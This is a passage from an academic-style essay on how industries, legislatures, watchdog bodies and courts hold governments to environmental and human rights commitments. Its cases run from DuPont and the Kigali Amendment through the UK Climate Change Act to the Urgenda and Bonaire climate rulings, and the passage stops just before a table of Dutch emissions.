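The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since even Maxwell and Briscoe hold that customers would not have paid for the substitutes unless governments restricted CFCs. The threat of regulation gave DuPont an interest in a treaty, and the treaty strengthened it. By 1991 DuPont was urging the EPA to speed up the phase-out. *How foes become allies* (Vormedal and Meckling 2023) offers a general theory of how companies move from opposing regulation to supporting it over several rounds of policymaking. Downs and colleagues may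 have been right that the first cuts were shallow, but such commitments can still create supporters for deeper cuts.

Companies can also misjudge what a rule will be worth to them. DuPont hoped to sell electronics manufacturers a replacement for CFC-113, the solvent they used for cleaning circuit boards. But many manufacturers switched to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning the boards altogether. Falkner (2005) reports in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that world consumption of CFC-113 fell by more than half between 1988 and 1992.

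### The Kigali Amendment

Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not destroy ozone but trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. In 2016, in Kigali, Rwanda, the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to an amendment to phase down HFCs as well. The US Congress passed a law to phase them down, the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act, in December 2020. The Senate approved the Kigali Amendment on 21 September 2022 by 69 votes to 27 (International Institute of Refrigeration, *US Senate votes to ratify the Kigali Amendment*).

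By then the lobby that DuPont had helped to found was called the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy. Kevin Fay, its director in 1986, still ran it and now wanted the treaty. In OPB's *The U.S. ratifies treaty to phase down HFCs* (2022), Fay called ratification "an enhancement of your market access" and named China as the fiercest competitor. The alliance estimated that ratification would create 33,000 American manufacturing jobs by 2027, increase exports by $5 billion and reduce imports by nearly $7 billion. Staying out would have exposed American companies to trade restrictions in the 2030s, according to HRAI's *US Senate Ratifies Kigali Amendment to Montreal Protocol*.

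These job figures came from an industry with an interest in the result, but they gave Republicans a reason to vote for a climate treaty. John Kennedy of Louisiana, a Republican sponsor of the domestic law, said the amendment would stop the United States from becoming a dumping ground for outdated Chinese products (Office of Sen. John Kennedy, *Kennedy statement on Kigali Amendment passage*, 2022). Other Republicans cited China to argue against the treaty. John Barrasso of Wyoming objected that the treaty classed China as a developing country and so gave it an extra decade to make HFCs (Washington Examiner, *Senate ratifies treaty to curb emissions of greenhouse gas refrigerants*).

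The AIM Act already required an 85 per cent reduction, so ratification probably changed American emissions very little. Its main value to the industry was access to foreign markets.

### Baptists and bootleggers

Environmental groups such as the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) also campaigned for Kigali. Economists call such alliances "Baptists and bootleggers", after the American preachers who wanted to ban Sunday liquor sales on moral grounds and the smugglers who profited from the ban.

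*Baptists and Bootleggers for the Environment* (DeSombre, 1995) used the idea to explain 13 American laws that threatened import restrictions against countries with weaker conservation rules. Existing rules already put American companies at a disadvantage against foreign competitors. The companies wanted those competitors to bear the same costs, and environmentalists wanted to protect more animals or habitats. American shrimp fishers, for example, had fought a requirement to fit their nets with escape hatches for sea turtles. In 1989 Congress barred shrimp imports from countries that did not protect turtles comparably.

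DeSombre later found no case in which environmentalists or industry alone had gotten other countries to adopt an American rule. Countries were most likely to adopt one when they depended on the American market and the threat of sanctions was credible. DeSombre's argument is about how rules spread, but it also applies to compliance. A company that has paid to meet a rule gains from watching whether foreign rivals meet it too, and it can report those that don't to its own government.

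### Exporters and trade agreements

Exporters defend trade agreements because they lose sales if another country retaliates for a breach. In 2003, after the World Trade Organization ruled against American steel tariffs, the European Union threatened duties on goods that included Florida citrus. This gave fruit growers a stake in steel policy, and President George W. Bush withdrew the tariffs before the duties took effect. In a study of Japanese and European farm trade, the political scientist Christina Davis found that combining several issues in one negotiation also gave other industries a reason to lobby for opening agricultural markets.

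Goldstein and Martin (2000), in *Legalization, Trade Liberalization, and Domestic Politics*, warn that more precise and binding trade rules can make cooperation harder. A vague promise to lower tariffs leaves most producers unsure whether it will hurt them. If the text lists the tariff on each product for the next ten years, a threatened shoemaker knows exactly what it will lose and can organise before the legislature votes. Precision helps exporters too, but people usually fight harder to keep a market they have than to win a new one. Campaigners who want exact wording so they can enforce a commitment may therefore make it harder to adopt. This is a version of Chaudoin's point about opponents mobilising.

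### Clean energy against fossil fuels

Companies spent over a billion dollars lobbying on climate issues in the United States between 2006 and 2009. *Corporate Environmental Performance and Lobbying* (Delmas, Lim and Nairn-Birch, 2016) found that the companies with the highest and lowest emissions spent more than those in between. This fits the idea that both companies that expect to lose from climate policy and those that expect to gain from it lobby.

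*Who Governs Climate Change?* examined whether such companies affect votes in Congress. In 2009 the House of Representatives narrowly passed a bill to cap emissions, which failed in the Senate. House members were less likely to support the bill if their districts had more carbon-intensive businesses, and more likely to support it if their districts had more clean-technology businesses. The shale gas boom had brought carbon-intensive firms to some districts because of their geology, so the researchers used it to check that they weren't simply measuring local politics. Conservative members responded most to local business, although organised public opinion could weaken the influence of business.

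The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 was a larger test. It subsidised clean energy, and much of the resulting investment went to Republican districts. The law's supporters hoped that the factories there would make it hard to repeal. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans publicly asked their leaders to preserve the energy tax credits. That July, almost all of them voted for a budget law that ended the credits for electric cars and cut short those for wind and solar power. Nuclear, geothermal and battery companies largely kept theirs. Local investment may have softened the repeal, but party loyalty and the wish for tax cuts mattered more.

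Carmakers disagreed over a 2023 European Union law that required all new cars to be free of carbon dioxide emissions from 2035. In 2025, Volvo Cars and Polestar joined more than 150 signatories in urging the European Commission to keep the target, while much of the German industry wanted it relaxed. In December the Commission proposed a 90 per cent cut instead of 100 per cent. The companies that had invested most in electric cars could not prevent this, though they may have helped to keep the change small.

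The Kigali vote went more smoothly because few American companies expected to lose from it. Georgetown Law's *The Kigali Amendment* contrasts the amendment's 69 votes with the Inflation Reduction Act, which needed the vice president's tie-breaking vote, and notes that the amendment does not regulate fossil fuels. DuPont could make both Freon and its replacement, whereas a coal company has little to offer a customer who switches to solar panels, so it has far more reason to fight regulation. Maxwell and Briscoe predicted this difficulty in 1997.

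### Defending only what pays

A company supports a commitment only as far as the commitment favours its own products and investments. In 1990 DuPont fought limits on HCFCs, substitutes that damaged the ozone layer less than CFCs, because it planned to use them to meet up to 40 per cent of future CFC demand. Greenpeace promoted refrigerators that used hydrocarbons, which don't harm ozone and warm the climate very little. By 1996 these refrigerators had taken 90 per cent of the German household market. Falkner reports that American safety rules and a refrigeration industry committed to HFCs kept them out of the United States. The treaty needed an amendment in Kigali partly because chemical companies had successfully promoted HFCs, the substitutes they wanted to sell.

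A dispute in 2026 shows how useful and how selective these companies are. In May the EPA gave supermarkets and cold-storage warehouses five or six more years to stop buying new equipment that runs on HFCs. The delay prolonged demand for the gases, though it did not itself breach the Kigali Amendment, which limits a country's total production and consumption. Hillphoenix, which makes supermarket refrigerators that use carbon dioxide, had tripled its workforce at a Georgia factory to meet the original deadlines. Chemnick (2026) reported in *EPA’s HFC delay tests Trump’s made in America agenda* that John Hurst, who now leads the alliance, complained that the EPA was "rewarding the companies that did not invest".

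The alliance and the main manufacturers' association, the Air-Conditioning, Heating, and Refrigeration Institute, sued in June. In August they asked the court to speed up the case because their members faced costs they could never recover (Cheuk, 2026, *Industry groups ask DC Circuit to fast-track lawsuit over HFC rollback*). Three other trade groups and the NRDC (2026) also sued. The two manufacturers' groups had also joined the EPA's side when a refrigerant company challenged the agency's powers under the AIM Act. The Supreme Court declined to hear that challenge in June (Kurt, 2026, *SCOTUS Declines to Hear Refrigerant Case Seeking to Curb EPA Power*).

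But manufacturers disagreed about the rollback. Alta Refrigeration, also based in Georgia, sued because it thought the EPA had not relaxed the rules enough, according to McKenna (2026), in *The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer*. Even the groups defending the old deadlines did not want the whole rule back. EPA records show that the alliance and the manufacturers' institute asked the agency in December 2023 to reconsider parts of it. The contractors' association ACCA and its two co-petitioners sued over the supermarket deadlines but welcomed another part of the rollback, which let installers use up existing stocks of home air conditioners.

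## Legislatures and independent watchdog bodies

The refrigeration companies could sue the Environmental Protection Agency in 2026 because Congress had written the HFC phase-down into a statute. Legislators can also cut off money for a policy that breaks an international commitment, question the ministers responsible, and set up an independent body to report on whether the government is complying. Passing a law or withholding money usually takes a majority, which the government normally has in a parliamentary system.

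### Statutes, money and questions

Parties to the Paris Agreement have no international duty to reach their targets, but a legislature can create a domestic duty by passing a framework climate law. This is a national statute that sets long-term emission targets and creates the duties and bodies needed to meet them. Courts can then apply the statute.

Legislators can use the budget to push through a rule that the executive dislikes. In 2005 the US Senate voted 90 to 9 to ban cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of detainees. The ban defined such treatment by the terms on which the United States had joined the torture convention. Congress put it in a defence spending bill that President George W. Bush needed. Later spending laws barred the Pentagon from using the funds they provided to violate the statutes that implement the convention. Bush signed the ban but said he would interpret it in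 line with his powers as commander in chief, so someone still had to check what interrogators did.

Questioning ministers is easier because it doesn't require a majority in the whole chamber. In June 2026 the British climate minister Katie White gave evidence to the House of Commons Environmental Audit Committee a week before asking the Commons to approve a new emissions limit, according to the parliamentary record reproduced by Westminster Brief (2026). But members of parliament (MPs) cannot by themselves measure emissions or judge a heat pump programme, so they need a body with expert staff. Britain's Parliament created one to monitor the British government, whereas the Helsinki Commission, which Congress created, monitors other governments.

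### How the UK Climate Change Act works

The *Climate Change Act 2008* was the first framework climate law in any country. It originally required net greenhouse gas emissions in 2050 to be at least 80 per cent below their 1990 level. Parliament raised the target to 100 per cent, or net zero, in 2019.

A target for 2050 puts little pressure on a minister who will probably leave office within a few years. The Act therefore also requires a limit for each five-year period, called a carbon budget. The minister must set it about twelve years ahead, prepare policies to meet it and report on them to Parliament. The seventh budget, which covers 2038 to 2042, allows the equivalent of 535 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or an average of 107 million tonnes a year. That is about 87 per cent below the 1990 level (Miliband 2026).

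The Act also set up the Climate Change Committee, an independent body of experts. It recommends a level for each budget, and a minister who chooses a different one must publish the reasons. The committee reports to Parliament every summer on whether the government is likely to meet the budgets and the 2050 target. Ministers must respond to its points by 15 October, but they don't have to accept them. They can also postpone the response by an order that takes effect unless Parliament objects.

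A government that misses a carbon budget has to tell Parliament how it will make up the excess in later years, though no minister is fined. Campaigners can also go to court if its plans look inadequate. In Dai's terms, the annual report makes supporters of climate policy more likely to notice a breach. It also does this early, while the ministers responsible may still be in office.

### How much of this came from the Paris Agreement?

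Parliament passed the Act seven years before the Paris Agreement, so the agreement cannot explain it. The agreement more plausibly influenced the net zero target. Ministers may change the 2050 target only after significant developments in climate science or in European or international law or policy, and the Paris Agreement was one. Yet in 2016 the committee advised against changing the target immediately. In 2019, after the UN's scientific panel had reported on the effects of 1.5°C of warming, the committee recommended net zero and argued that this would fulfil Britain's commitment under the Paris Agreement. Both the agreement and the new science contributed, but their effects cannot be reliably separated.

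Britain's Climate Change Act requires ministers to set carbon budgets with a view to complying with the country's international obligations. This duty may be weaker than it seems, because countries are not legally bound to achieve the targets in their nationally determined contributions (NDCs) under the Paris Agreement. A carbon budget too loose to meet Britain's NDC target would therefore not necessarily break the Act. As things stand, a government could stay within its carbon budget and still miss that target. Britain has pledged a 68 per cent cut in emissions by 2030, but the budget for 2028 to 2032, which Parliament approved before it adopted net zero, is equivalent to a cut of about 57 per cent.

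Parliament requires the Climate Change Committee to report on the carbon budgets and the 2050 target, but the committee's annual public reports also track the Paris pledge, which carries no international penalties. *Progress in reducing emissions* (2025) found that credible plans, or plans with some risks, covered 61 per cent of the cuts needed for 2030. In 2026, the committee warned that emissions would have to fall almost twice as fast to keep the pledge within reach. The government had closed some gaps, but 17 per cent of the necessary cuts had no plan, according to the climate news site Carbon Brief.

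In other countries, the evidence linking climate laws to international agreements is suggestive. Climate Policy's *National Action on Climate Change Now Covers 89% of Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2018) reports that national laws and strategies spread fastest around the time of major agreements, especially during the negotiations over the Copenhagen Accord of 2009. But the same public concern could have produced both the laws and the agreements. Averchenkova (2018), in *10 Years of the UK Climate Change Act*, counted 106 climate laws and policies that governments had adopted since the Paris Agreement, of which 28 mentioned the agreement or NDCs. These mentions don't prove that the agreement influenced the laws and policies, and governments may also have responded to it without mentioning it.

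### Has the committee changed policy?

Most of the evidence comes from people who work with the Act. Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan (2021), in *The impact of strategic climate legislation*, interviewed experts who believed the Act had made British climate policy better informed and more forward-looking, but disagreed about whether it protected that policy against political backsliding. LSE's *Impacts of climate framework laws* (2024), which draws on 73 interviews in Germany, Ireland and New Zealand, found that the laws had improved governance and debate, but that their effects on emissions were harder to assess. People who spend their careers on a law may overrate it, though the British experts' disagreement about backsliding suggests they weren't simply praising their own work.

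The committee's clearest success is in electricity. Gransaull, Rhodes and Fairbrother (2023) credit its recommendations with a key role in shaping the electricity market reform of 2013, which guaranteed wind farm builders a price for their power. They also cite earlier studies that found the Act helped speed up the move to cleaner power. Britain would have burned less coal anyway, because European pollution rules were closing old power stations and gas was available. The country also met its first three carbon budgets, but the recession after 2008 made this easier.

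Parliament has used the Act to improve its own scrutiny. The sixth carbon budget went to a small committee in 2021 and never had a full Commons debate, as Smeeton notes in *Analysis*, a briefing on the seventh budget. The Environmental Audit Committee asked the government not to repeat this, and Beyond the Vote (2026), which summarises parliamentary papers, reports that ministers agreed. The government risked little by agreeing because it was sure to win the vote.

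### Climate laws and emissions across countries

Eskander and Fankhauser (2020), in *Reduction in greenhouse gas emissions by national climate legislation*, made an early attempt to measure what such laws achieve. They counted 1,092 laws and executive policies aimed at cutting emissions in 133 countries between 1999 and 2016, and compared the number in force with each country's carbon dioxide emissions per unit of economic output. Their model controlled for income, trade, the weather, the business cycle and the rule of law, as well as for lasting differences between countries and for worldwide trends. Their main estimate amounts to

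ln(*emissions*/*GDP*) = −0.0078*R* − 0.0179*O* + other factors,

where *R* is the number of laws from the previous three years and *O* the number of older ones. A country with two recent laws and five older ones would have emissions about 10 per cent lower than without them. By this reckoning, climate laws cut global emissions by 5.9 billion tonnes in 2016, more than the United States emitted that year.

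Acts of parliament accounted for nearly all of the effect. Each older act was associated with a reduction of about 2.5 per cent, while executive orders had no significant effect. Laws also seemed to have a much larger effect where the rule of law was strong. Both results fit the idea that statutes give people at home something to enforce.

However, the method has a serious weakness. A government determined to cut emissions will pass more climate laws and also reduce emissions in other ways, and the model attributes all of the reductions to the laws. Eskander and Fankhauser argue that the variety of laws in their data makes a spurious correlation unlikely, but variety doesn't solve this problem. They also give a framework law the same weight as a rule on biodiesel, so their results provide little evidence about framework laws in particular.

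Arvanitopoulos, Bulian and colleagues (2026), in *Climate policy portfolios that accelerate emission reductions*, applied a similar model to 3,917 policies in 43 large or wealthy economies from 2000 to 2022. They estimated that these policies reduced emissions by 3.1 billion tonnes in 2022. This is lower than the earlier estimate, which covered different countries and policies. In countries with a ratified target for cutting emissions below their 1990 level, each additional policy was associated with about 0.15 per cent lower emissions per unit of output. In countries without such a target, additional policies had no significant effect. Targets may make policies work better, or governments that adopt targets may take their policies more seriously.

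The researchers also tried to measure the effect of independent advisory bodies like the Climate Change Committee, but too few countries had had one for long enough. They acknowledge that the method used by Annika Stechemesser and colleagues supports firmer causal claims. Stechemesser's team looked for abrupt falls in emissions soon after governments introduced or tightened policies, and found 69, totalling between 0.6 and 1.8 billion tonnes. That method misses gradual effects, which are what one would expect from a framework law. Climate laws have probably reduced emissions, but nobody has yet shown how much of that is due to watchdogs.

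### Watchdogs for human rights

More than 100 countries have a national human rights institution, a public body such as a commission or ombudsman that promotes human rights and monitors whether the government respects them. The UN General Assembly endorsed standards for these institutions in 1993. The standards, called the Paris Principles (unrelated to the Paris climate agreement), call for a broad legal mandate, independence from the government and adequate funding. Many institutions investigate complaints, visit prisons and send their own reports to UN committees, so they can supply the kind of evidence that made reviews under the torture convention more useful.

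Wade Cole and Francisco Ramirez found in 2013 that national human rights institutions were associated with less torture, killing and similar abuse, but not with better protection of civil and political rights. The association may not be causal, because a government that creates a watchdog, like one that signs a treaty, may already intend to behave better. Katerina Linos and Tom Pegram compared these institutions in 2017 and found that formal safeguards made them more effective, even under authoritarian governments. The power to handle complaints was especially useful because it helped an institution win broad public support. An ombudsman who has helped thousands of people with complaints about pensions or police misconduct has supporters who can oppose a minister's attempt to cut the budget.

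Governments can also keep a watchdog body but fill it with loyalists. An international network of these institutions grades its members, and in 2022 it downgraded Hungary's ombudsman, who had failed to speak out on several politically sensitive issues.

Some parliaments have a human rights committee. Britain's, which draws its members from both Houses, checks whether bills are compatible with the country's human rights commitments. In February 2024 it concluded that a bill declaring Rwanda a safe country for asylum seekers was incompatible with them. The government's majority passed the bill in April anyway. The plan to send people to Rwanda ended in July, after the government lost an election.

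### When the majority turns against the law

MPs from a governing party have little to gain from embarrassing their own ministers, who control promotions and whose failures may cost those MPs their seats. The opposition has a motive to expose these failures but lacks the votes to act alone. This matters less when both sides support the commitment, because each can then accuse the other of doing too little. In Britain, both sides supported climate targets for more than a decade. Only a handful of MPs opposed the Climate Change Act in 2008, and a Conservative government later raised the target to net zero.

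That agreement has ended. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Act if her party won a majority at the next election. Ward (2025) criticised the pledge in *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*. Reform UK, led by Nigel Farage, also campaigns against net zero, and Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2026) lists 45 of its claims about climate and energy as false or misleading. When the Commons approved the seventh carbon budget in June 2026, Labour, the Liberal Democrats and the Greens voted for it and the Conservatives and Reform opposed it (Holder, *'A decisive moment'*, 2026).

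*Zero sum game* (2026), a report by MPs on the Energy Security and Net Zero Committee, argues that the consensus that produced the Act broke down because people wrongly blamed the move to clean energy for high gas prices and the cost of living. Most of the committee's members belong to the Labour Party, which supports net zero, and critics of the policy would dispute this account. Whatever the cause, the Act's procedures did not preserve that consensus.

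A new majority can remove domestic checks on a government, as happened in Canada. In 2007 opposition parties outvoted a minority Conservative government and passed a law requiring it to plan how Canada would meet its Kyoto target. The government published plans that would not meet the target. After winning a majority in 2011, the Conservatives withdrew Canada from the Kyoto Protocol and passed a budget act that repealed the law and abolished the advisory body that had been assessing the government's climate plans.

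A government can also keep a framework law but weaken it. New Zealand's law required a cut of 24 to 47 per cent in methane from farming and waste by 2050, compared with 2017. Its Climate Change Commission, modelled partly on the British committee, recommended raising the target to at least 35 to 47 per cent. The government rejected this advice in October 2025 and chose 14 to 24 per cent, and Parliament changed the law before the end of the year. Ministers argued that because methane breaks down quickly, the smaller cut would be enough to stop it from adding to warming. Farmers' organisations had lobbied for a lower target.

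Such reversals are still the exception. Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government found that climate policies in 37 jurisdictions had become stronger on balance in 2024 and the first half of 2025. A government can let a summit promise lapse without telling anyone, but it has to repeal a statute openly, which gives the law's supporters time to organise.

A simple majority in Parliament could repeal Britain's Climate Change Act. The country would remain a party to the Paris Agreement and would still have to submit a new target to the UN every five years. But the Climate Change Committee exists under the Act, so unless Parliament gave it another legal basis, nobody would have a statutory duty to tell MPs each summer whether the government was on course.

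## Courts and non-binding climate targets

A government that ignores its own watchdog may still be challenged in court. Climate targets are hard to enforce this way because most create no duty under international law, and judges do not enforce a political promise on its own. Claimants have therefore relied on national rules that do bind the government, such as a duty of care, a constitutional right or a statute, and used the target to work out what those rules require. They need a legal hook, meaning wording that lets someone inside the country demand information, a decision or a remedy. They also need standing, the legal right to bring the particular case.

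In *Global Trends in Climate Change Litigation* (2026), Setzer and Higham count 249 new climate cases in 2025 and more than 3,600 since 1986, in 62 countries. The United States accounts for 2,078 of them. Few cases worldwide concern national targets. At least 163 cases since 2015 have challenged the ambition or implementation of a government's climate policy as a whole, 15 of them in 2025. About 12 per cent of the cases filed in 2025 aimed to prevent, delay or reverse climate action, so a rising total doesn't necessarily put more pressure on governments to keep their promises.

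### How Dutch judges arrived at 25 per cent

In November 2012 Urgenda, a Dutch environmental foundation, asked the prime minister to cut the country's emissions to 40 per cent below 1990 levels by 2020. The government refused, and Urgenda sued. In June 2015 the district court in The Hague ordered a cut of at least 25 per cent, and two higher courts upheld the order.

Mayer (2023) points out in *The Contribution of Urgenda to the Mitigation of Climate Change* that the legal basis changed on appeal. The district judges relied on the state's duty of care in tort law, the law of civil wrongs, and used climate agreements to decide how much care the state owed. The appeal judges in 2018 and the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) relied instead on the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights, which Dutch courts can apply directly because the country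 has a monist system.

Neither side disputed that climate change was dangerous. The Dutch Supreme Court held that a state which knows of a real and immediate risk to people's lives or welfare must take suitable measures, even if the harm is decades away and threatens the whole population. The government argued that Dutch emissions were too small to matter. The judges replied that any country could use this argument to avoid its responsibility, and that the UN climate convention requires each country to do its part.

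The judges then had to decide how large the Dutch share of emissions cuts should be. They accepted that politicians should normally settle this, and that the cuts discussed at UN climate conferences are not binding. But they thought a court could identify a minimum if governments and scientists clearly agreed on one. They took this method from the European Court of Human Rights, which interprets the convention in light of "common ground" among states and may use agreements the state in question has not ratified.

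The 25 per cent figure came from a 2007 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific panel. In one of its scenarios, developed countries cut their emissions by 25 to 40 per cent by 2020, which would give a good chance of keeping warming below 2°C. Governments then endorsed this range at successive UN conferences, including Cancún, Durban and Doha. The Dutch government had aimed for 30 per cent until 2011, when it switched to a European Union target of 20 per cent. By the time of the final ruling it was aiming for 49 per cent by 2030, and it had told the appeal judges that a straight-line path to this target meant a 28 per cent cut by 2020. It never explained why 20 per cent was enough, so the judges held it to 25 per cent, the bottom of the range.

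The government objected that the range applied to developed countries as a group. The judges answered that the UN convention makes each state individually responsible, and that the Netherlands, with its high emissions per person, had given no reason to do less than the others. This seems the weakest step in the argument, since a group can cut its emissions by 25 per cent while some members cut less. In *The Urgenda Case in the Netherlands on Climate Change*, van der Schyff (2020) also finds gaps in the legal grounds and argues that the courts relied heavily on international law when the Dutch constitution needed attention too.

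The human rights convention was binding but contained no emissions figure, and the figure came from climate conference texts that weren't binding, so neither source would have been enough alone. It also mattered that governments had repeated the same figure for years.

### A constitutional duty in Germany

Germany's constitution requires the state to protect the natural foundations of life, with responsibility for future generations. It doesn't mention greenhouse gases or temperatures. In March 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court used the Paris Agreement to define this duty more precisely, in a case brought by Luisa Neubauer and other young people against the 2019 climate law.

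Parliament had written the Paris temperature goal into that law, so the judges could treat the goal as parliament's own definition of the constitutional duty. They then considered government advisers' estimate that Germany had a remaining budget of 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020, consistent with warming of 1.75°C. The law required a 55 per cent cut by 2030, but emissions at its yearly limits would have left less than a billion tonnes of that budget for all the years after.

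The judges reasoned that the law threatened the future freedom of people who were young in 2021, because they would later face drastic restrictions on almost everything that involves burning fuel. The court gave parliament until the end of 2022 to say how emissions would fall after 2030, but it didn't declare the 55 per cent target too low.

Parliament acted within three months and went further than the judges had required. It raised the 2030 target to 65 per cent and moved the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. A federal election was due that September and the Greens were doing well in the polls, so the governing parties had a strong reason not to appear reluctant. The ruling seems to have worked partly through electoral pressure, in line with Dai's model.

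### Statutes that require a credible plan

In Ireland, a 2015 law required the government to publish a plan specifying how the country would move to a low-carbon economy by 2050. The campaign group Friends of the Irish Environment argued that the plan published in 2017 was too vague, and in July 2020 the Supreme Court unanimously agreed. The court held that a reasonable and interested member of the public should be able to read the plan and judge whether it was realistic. It quashed the plan, and the government had to write another.

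The group also argued that the plan violated human rights, but the judges held that the group had no standing to make this claim because a company has no right to life or bodily integrity. Urgenda had overcome a similar obstacle because Dutch law lets organisations sue on behalf of people with a shared interest.

British campaigners have twice won court cases over ministers' duty under the Climate Change Act to prepare policies that meet the carbon budgets. In July 2022 the High Court found the government's net zero strategy unlawful. Officials had calculated that the policies they could quantify would deliver only about 95 per cent of the cuts needed for the sixth carbon budget, and they had not told the minister how much each policy would contribute. Parliament had not received the figures either. The government published a new plan in March 2023, and in May 2024 the court found that unlawful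 too, because the minister had wrongly assumed that every policy would deliver its full savings. The government published a third plan in October 2025.

The rulings mattered even though the gap was only five per cent, because they made ministers disclose figures that opposition parties, journalists and the Climate Change Committee could use. The shadow reports on torture similarly gave a UN committee information to compare with governments' accounts.

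Canadian courts used to be less receptive. When Friends of the Earth tried to enforce the 2007 law on Canada's Kyoto target, the Federal Court held in 2008 that Parliament, not judges, should decide whether the government's plan was good enough. A case under a newer statute, the Net-Zero Accountability Act, is now testing that position. In June 2026 two organisations and three activists asked the court either to order the government to bring its 2030 plan into line with the Act or to declare the plan unlawful. Government lawyers argued that the court had no power to order steps towards the target. On 18 September Justice Patrick Gleeson refused to dismiss the case, according to The Canadian Press' *Judge rejects federal bid to quash case over greenhouse gas emission targets* (2026). The claimants may still lose, because Gleeson decided only that the government had not met the high bar for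 ending the case at that stage.

### A treaty that outranks statutes in Brazil

Brazil set up a climate fund by law in 2009. President Jair Bolsonaro's government left it idle after taking office in 2019, and four opposition parties challenged this in the Supreme Federal Court. In 2022 the court ruled by ten votes to one that the government had a constitutional duty to run the fund and spend its money.

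In Brazil, human rights treaties that Congress has approved in the ordinary way rank below the constitution but above statutes. Justice Luís Roberto Barroso, who wrote the leading opinion, held that environmental treaties are a kind of human rights treaty and so have the same rank. If later judges follow his reasoning, the government could not rely on a statute that conflicts with the Paris Agreement.

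The Paris Agreement's higher rank may not have decided the case, since the constitution already protects the environment and a statute had created the fund. It also doesn't make Brazil's national target binding, because the agreement doesn't make such targets binding. But the ruling strengthens the argument against a government that does nothing.

### Two refusals

The British Supreme Court took a much narrower view of the Paris Agreement in December 2020. Campaigners had challenged the government's policy statement in favour of a third runway at Heathrow airport. By law, the statement had to explain how it took account of "Government policy" on climate change, and the Court of Appeal had ruled that this included the commitment to the Paris Agreement. The Supreme Court held instead that the phrase covered only clear, established written policy, and that ratifying a treaty does not create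 such policy at home. It also found that ministers had taken the agreement into account through the Climate Change Act and could decide how much weight to give it.

The challenge based on the same international promise therefore failed in the Heathrow case, while challenges based on a domestic statute defeated two government plans soon afterwards, as one would expect in a dualist system.

On 2 September 2026, the General Court of the European Union ruled out another way to challenge climate targets. Two networks of campaign groups, the Global Legal Action Network and CAN-Europe, considered the EU's 2030 target too weak. They challenged it indirectly, through a European Commission decision that set yearly emission limits for member states. They relied on the EU's Aarhus Regulation, which lets environmental groups ask EU bodies to review their own decisions. The court held that groups cannot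 use this procedure to challenge a target set by the EU's legislature, because the Commission has no power to change legislation when implementing it.

In *Who Can Demand Justification for the EU's Climate Ambition?*, Eckes and Mähönen (2026) had expected that result but worry about its consequences. Challenging EU climate laws directly is almost impossible, since the EU's highest court ruled in 2021 that families affected by climate change had no standing to do so. If the indirect route is closed too, citizens can ask national judges to examine national targets but have hardly any way to get EU judges to examine the European targets from which many of them derive.

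### What KlimaSeniorinnen and the World Court changed

The European Court of Human Rights had not yet ruled on climate change when the Dutch Supreme Court decided *Urgenda*. It first did so in April 2024, on a complaint by KlimaSeniorinnen, an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women who argued that heatwaves threatened their health. The court held by 16 votes to 1 that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life.

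The ruling matters beyond Switzerland because courts in all 46 Council of Europe member states are expected to follow the European court's interpretation. The ruling requires states to set a path to net zero with intermediate targets, quantify their remaining emissions (for example, in a carbon budget), and show whether they are on course. According to Verfassungsblog's *The Bonaire Climate Case* (2026), governments have little discretion over whether to set such goals but much more over how to reach them.

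The judges also favoured organised groups over individuals. They let the association bring its complaint but rejected the separate complaints of four women. An individual has to show an especially severe personal effect, because otherwise almost anyone in Europe could have sued over the climate.

The judgment left open how ambitious a national target must be, referring instead to states' other duties under national and international law. The International Court of Justice partly answered that question in its advisory opinion of July 2025, which said a target must reflect a state's highest possible ambition. It added that a state that breaches its climate obligations commits an unlawful act. National judges don't have to follow the opinion, but it gives them an authoritative reading of treaties that bind their governments.

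### The Bonaire judgment

A Dutch court soon used both. Greenpeace and eight residents of Bonaire, a low-lying Caribbean island of about 26,000 people that is part of the Netherlands, sued the state. The judges let only Greenpeace proceed because its claim already covered the residents' interests, according to Climate Case Chart's *Greenpeace Netherlands and 8 citizens of Bonaire v the Netherlands*. On 28 January 2026 they ruled that the state had violated the islanders' right to private and family life, and had discriminated against them by preparing for climate change later and less systematically on Bonaire than in the European part of the Netherlands.

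The Dutch climate law sets a non-binding target of cutting emissions to 55 per cent below 1990 levels by 2030. The Hague District Court's summary of its judgment, *Dutch State insufficiently protects Bonaire inhabitants against climate change*, puts the chance of meeting the target at less than 5 per cent. The government also had no concrete measures for 2030 to 2050 and had not said how much the country could still emit.

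The court assessed the target against a UN climate decision that calls for a 43 per cent cut in global emissions by 2030, compared with 2019. The Dutch target uses a different base year, but the sector figures in Statistics Netherlands' *Increase in greenhouse gas emissions in 2025* (2026) allow a rough comparison. A 43 per cent cut from the Dutch level of 2019 would leave about 105 million tonnes a year, and the Dutch target allows 102 million. On these figures, the Netherlands is promising a slightly larger cut than the UN decision calls for worldwide. The judges still saw strong signs that the target fell short of what the UN expects of developed countries. Dutch targets leave out much of the pollution from aviation and shipping, and the government had not explained why its share was fair when Dutch emissions per person are well above the global average.

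Verfassungsblog criticises the Dutch judges for treating the UN climate conference decision almost as if it were part of a treaty. The International Court of Justice had said that such decisions are sometimes binding and can otherwise help to interpret treaties, but the judges did not work through that distinction. In *Urgenda*, the Supreme Court had been more careful, calling for restraint with non-binding texts and reserving its method for clear-cut cases.

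Greenpeace had asked for net zero emissions within the Netherlands by 2040, but the court refused to set any figure. It gave the state 18 months to write binding interim targets for the whole economy into national law and to publish its remaining emission allowance. The state must also have an adaptation plan for Bonaire that it can carry out by 2030.

The Dutch government announced in April 2026 that it would appeal the Bonaire ruling, and De Telegraaf reported that ministers considered it "substantively flawed" (Dutch News' *Dutch government will appeal against Bonaire climate ruling* (2026)). The order applies during the appeal, so the deadline for new targets is still late July 2027. The Daily Herald's *Dutch continue appeal in Bonaire climate case* (2026) reports that adaptation work is also continuing.

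### Dutch emissions after Urgenda

*Urgenda* is the best case for measuring what a ruling achieves, because the order set a numerical target and a deadline. The table shows totals of the sector figures from Statistics Netherlands.

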